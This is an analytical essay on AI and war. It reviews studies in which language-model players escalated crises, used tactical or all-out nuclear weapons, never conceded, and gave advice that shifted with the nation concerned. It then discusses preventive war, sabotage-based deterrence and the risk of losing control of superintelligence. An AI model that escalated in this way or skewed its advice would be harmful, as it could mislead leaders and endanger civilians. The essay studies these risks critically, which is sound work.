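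Stage 1 offers the best opportunity, but the war game gives some reason to doubt that people would use it well. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well its crew had trained. Neither made a statistically significant difference to the teams' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but one would hope that accuracy and training had a large effect on what the teams recommended.

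Stage 4 depends on whether China believes the first shots were an accident. The United States could call to explain, but Chinese officials would have to take the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary.

### War games from RAND to language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak et al., 2020) describes a RAND war game set in a future East Asian conflict. The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players did not intend. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve, so a switch to automatic can serve as a threat as well as a precaution. Crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, which makes sense if an attacker expects a stronger response to deaths. A single game cannot show how likely these outcomes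 are, only that they are possible.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players running invented countries. All of the models were prone to sudden escalation, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) showed that two simple changes to the same kind of game substantially reduced the escalation, so the models' tendency to escalate was not fixed.

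Lamparth and colleagues compared the 214 experts in their Taiwan game with three OpenAI models, all now far out of date. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only 10 and 9. Those two were more likely than the experts to let the new weapon select targets automatically, yet all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The models simulated discussions among the president's advisers, which Lamparth and colleagues described as having a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that the advisers were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome.

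### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In each game, language models led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

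In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats. In 95 per cent, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76 per cent at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
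| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, in games without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, in games with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The other side saw the result but could not tell that it was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of games.

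The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when they were losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. When a model threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games and lost every game against another model, but with one it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the last. A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may therefore behave very differently when time is short, which matters if armed forces want AI precisely for urgent decisions.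 However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory generally moved towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession usually moved closer to defeat and got nothing in return. Real leaders can gain a great deal by making concessions, above all their country's survival.

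### Why the experiments disagree

A small experiment suggests that a game's objective affects whether AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference between the two studies affected the results.

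Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' tendency to escalate to their training texts. Books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. Governments' private doubts rarely appear in the training data. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since escalation might require both a learned tendency to reason in terms of threats and an objective that rewards it.

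In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026), Touchent asked nine models for a single move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. Several launched almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was already winning, but never when the same prompt was in Japanese. Touchent links this to the moral language the model used when reasoning in Japanese, although the prompt never mentioned morality.

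Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. On average, they chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions.

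Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in all of Touchent's English-language runs, used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64 per cent of Payne's games, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a game contains many decisions. A 2 per cent chance on each of 16 turns gives a 28 per cent chance of nuclear use at some point in the game. The rest probably comes from differences in the rules, the objective and the available choices, so no single figure describes how dangerous the model is.

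Tests of newer models are scarce and informal. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The results suggest that a newer model's advice can still depend heavily on which country it concerns, although the test did not involve a nuclear strike.

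As far as outsiders know, no state lets a language model decide whether to go to war. Panda and Reddie therefore call it a mistake to treat games between models as evidence of how human leaders would behave. The results are more relevant to the advice leaders receive. An officer who asks a model for options only once may get a list that includes a nuclear threat and never learn that the same question usually produces something milder. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that when a language model both plays a country in a war game and referees it, the model determines what the country attempts and what happens as a result. Planners could then mistake the model's tendencies for facts about the enemy.

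### Better information and the wish for control

AI could also calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and early reports blamed Russia. Within hours President Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Software that combined radar tracks more quickly might have helped leaders learn the missile's origin sooner.

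That case went well partly because nobody had to respond before the facts were clear. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information while speeding up escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that speed and lack of emotion, often seen as strengths of AI, can be weaknesses in a crisis. Leaders may need to slow events down, imagine how the other side feels and give tempers time to cool.

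Leaders also want to keep control, as Trump did when he called off the strike on Iran. But at stages 2 and 3 of the Taiwan scenario, this would help only if someone had set limits on the weapons beforehand. A government could restrict automatic defences to incoming missiles. It could also program its drones to stop after one round of fire and wait for orders, much as the futures exchange paused trading during the 2010 flash crash, though the drones would be vulnerable if the enemy's kept attacking.

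An agreement would reduce that vulnerability. Altmann and Sauer consider one in which the leading powers would keep their swarms apart and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state with such swarms would accept the loss of military power. The ban on nuclear targets might be easier to accept than keeping the swarms apart, because the swarms could still fight each other.

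## When a rival's growing lead makes war look attractive

A state can also deliberately start a preventive war, which it fights because it expects to be weaker later. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted to fight before Russia finished a large expansion of its army, due by about 1917. Preventive war differs from pre-emption, in which a state attacks because it believes its enemy is about to. A preventive war could begin when there is no crisis for diplomats to defuse.

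### Promises that a rising state will not keep

War destroys things that both sides value, so some deal would usually leave both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side hides its strengths or bluffs about them. Another is the commitment problem. No authority above states can enforce a bargain, so a deal can fail because one side will later have a reason to break it.

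Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how a shift in power can lead to preventive war. To avoid war with a rival that is still stronger, a rising state may have to promise it a generous share of whatever they disagree about for years to come. Once the rising state is stronger, it no longer needs to keep that promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken about the other.

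The commitment problem can also lead to pre-emption. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If a state has an 80 per cent chance of winning when it attacks first and a 30 per cent chance when its enemy does, no peaceful deal is secure unless the two sides' combined costs of war are at least half the value of what is in dispute (0.8 − 0.3). Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, but he thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle.

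### When fighting now beats waiting

A two-period example shows how far a state's power has to fall before it would attack. In it, two states dispute something worth 1 per period to whichever holds it.

- p1 is the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and p2 is its chance in the second period.
- c is what a war would cost it.
- d is how much it values the second period compared with the first.

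If the declining state attacks now and wins, it holds the prize in both periods, so attacking is worth p1(1 + d) − c. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize now, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will give it only what it could gain by fighting then, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d × (the larger of 0 and p2 − c).

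The table uses p1 = 0.7 and d = 0.9. The cost of war is 0.1 unless the row gives another figure.

| Case | Attack now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p2 falls to 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.18 | Attack |
| p2 falls only to 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.36 | Wait |
| p2 falls to 0.3, but nuclear retaliation raises the cost to 1 | 0.33 | 1 | Wait |
| The same, with an 80% chance of disarming the rival first | 1.05 | 1.02 | Attack |
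| The same 80% chance, but retaliation would cost 10 | −0.75 | 1 | Wait |

In the first row, the declining state would accept peace if it could count on 26 per cent of the prize in the second period. The rising state would promise that much, because peace would still be worth 0.67 to it, compared with 0.47 for war. But both states know that in the second period the rising state will have to concede only 20 per cent.

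Nuclear weapons normally remove the temptation by making war too destructive. It returns when leaders hope to disarm the rival, because a successful first strike would leave the rival little to retaliate with. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected loss from war falls from 1 to 0.28. If retaliation would cause a loss of 10, which is nearer to what losing several cities would mean, leaders would have to be about 98 per cent sure of success. Such confidence is hard to justify because it is difficult to find every launcher and submarine.

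The example also assumes that the loser gives up only the prize. Leaders who expected a victorious rival to destroy their state would see defeat as far worse. If they valued defeat at −3 per period instead of 0, attacking would be the better choice even at a cost of 1 and with no chance of disarming the rival (−1.38 against −1.52). Beliefs about what a rival would do with a lead in AI therefore matter as much as the size of the lead.

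### Earlier chances to stop a rival

The United States had its best chance to fight a preventive war just after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, some American officials wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly in 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. An American military study had concluded in 1949 that the planned atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender (so p1 in the example was too low), and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response (so c was too high).

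American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 an American envoy raised the programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China's first test. A State Department study had argued that a few Chinese bombs would barely change the balance of power, so p2 would have been only slightly lower than p1. The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, after border clashes with China, but did not carry it out.

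On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce material for bombs. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so Israel had little reason to fear retaliation. The attack encouraged Iraq to start a larger secret programme based on enriching uranium, which was harder to detect. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

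All three cases fit the theory, although American leaders also had moral objections to starting a war, which the example leaves out. But they test the theory only mildly, because a Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly without threatening to give the Soviet Union control over the United States, which is what some people fear from a rival with vastly superior AI. Shifts that large have been unusual, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Anyone who expects AI to cause a preventive war must also expect it to change the balance of power much faster than ordinary economic growth does.

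### Who would attack whom over AI

In the example, a state with less than a 58 per cent chance of winning now would never attack, however much it expected to decline. China and Russia trail the United States in AI, but neither could be confident of winning a war against it today. The theory therefore suggests that a more likely attacker is a state that is still ahead but fears losing its lead, such as the United States if China began to overtake it. A weaker state might still attack out of desperation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models.

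*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers whether the United States and China would go to war to stop each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful.

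On the other side, Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think war would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race for AI would raise the stakes of the dispute over the island, which could already lead to war.

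The argument about science fiction has weakened somewhat now that the American and Chinese leaders discuss AI at summits. The argument about nuclear weapons is stronger because it holds even if leaders take superintelligence seriously. It would fail only if they feared domination more than nuclear war, or believed they could disarm their rival.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: it could lead to war, the United States could lose it, or the winner could lose control of the AI. The third danger complicates the commitment problem, because a state might trust a rival's intentions completely and still want to stop its project for fear that the rival could not control what it built. But no state wants its rivals to lose control, so all have a reason to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised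 use of nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a race to superintelligence has begun. China's public statements and behaviour do not suggest one, and the United States has allowed sales of powerful chips to China. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese planner who believed this would have good reason to fear an American lead.

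### A lead that nobody can measure

AI capabilities are hard to observe, so each side may overestimate its own position and expect to win. Fearon writes that in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better plan than Russia realised, but if Japan had tried to make Russia compromise by explaining the plan, it would have ruined the plan. A state with a secret way into its rival's computers would have the same problem, because the rival would block it as soon as it found out.

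It is as hard to tell which side is gaining as to tell which side is ahead. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses this case to argue that watching chips and data centres is not enough to track progress, since better algorithms can bring sudden gains without visible construction. A state might therefore fear that it is falling behind when it is not, or miss a real decline.

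### Threatening sabotage instead of war

A state worried about a rival's AI has options short of war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (co-founder of Scale AI) proposed a system of deterrence based on such options, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to use AI to dominate the others, the others would sabotage its project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a series of increasingly severe possible measures, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies.

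The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which deters by threatening punishment after an attack. Sabotage would instead stop the dangerous project directly, so it could work even if the victim never learned who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage. Their main example is a large fleet of AI systems that develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. They also recommend inspections, and would discourage states from protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a step towards domination.

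Critics have questioned whether states could see enough of a rival's progress to make this work. Suppose a government rates the harm of being dominated at 10 and the harm of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, at 1. If it expects the sabotage to succeed, it should attack whenever it puts the chance that its rival is close to dominance above 10 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, about nine in ten attacks made just above that threshold would hit a project that was not close to dominance. AI Frontiers adds that each side might attack early because it expected the other to do so.

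Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but a state that has prepared its tools and plans for sabotage can also act more quickly on a mistaken belief. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks AI that improves itself might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years.

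A different objection is that the threat may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having rivals destroy it. If rivals had a 70 per cent chance of stopping the project, a determined state would still have a 30 per cent chance of success by continuing and none by giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push such a state towards less risky research methods and force it to spend money on defence. This is a weaker claim than saying that no state would try.

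The proposal also depends on AI staying easy to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave rivals without an obvious target. AI might also make computer networks much harder to break into. If cyberattacks stopped working, the remaining threat would be missiles. A state might then fire at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training the world's most advanced AI, and the owner might have nuclear weapons.

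Researchers at RAND have proposed nearly the opposite policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. They think the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours combining resilience with mutual restraint.

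Resilience would calm a crisis in much the same way as second-strike capability. But a project that nobody can stop would be more frightening if it could bring domination, so the case for resilience depends on how decisive a lead would be. Resilience looks safer if leads last only months, because rivals can wait and catch up. But if a lead could become permanent, rivals would have a strong reason to attack before the defences were complete.

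### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that reaching AI with general human ability sooner could reduce the danger. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before it arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still deeply unsure about each other. A faster transition would shorten the period, and the resulting AI could then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

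A shorter race is safer only if the yearly risk of war doesn't rise too much. A 1 per cent yearly risk adds up to 18 per cent over 20 years. Over five years, a 3 per cent yearly risk adds up to 14 per cent, but a 5 per cent yearly risk adds up to 23 per cent. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a reason to expect a higher yearly risk. He notes that three leading AI companies have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do so.

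Kreps also assumes that governments can see roughly how well their rivals' models perform and how much computing power they use. She recognises that a state that shares this information may lose out to one that doesn't, and suggests that states could open up in small steps. But a race gives them more reason to hide their progress. Her argument therefore supports openness more than it supports speed.

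Openness would not solve the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything. Powell's example is Britain's attempt to satisfy Hitler, in which more information made war more likely. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became increasingly sure that they could not satisfy him, and in September they went to war.

The effect of openness about AI would similarly depend on what it revealed. China would have little reason to act if it could see that American models were only a few months ahead and that the gap was stable. But if it could see the gap widening every month, it would also know roughly how long it had left to stop that.
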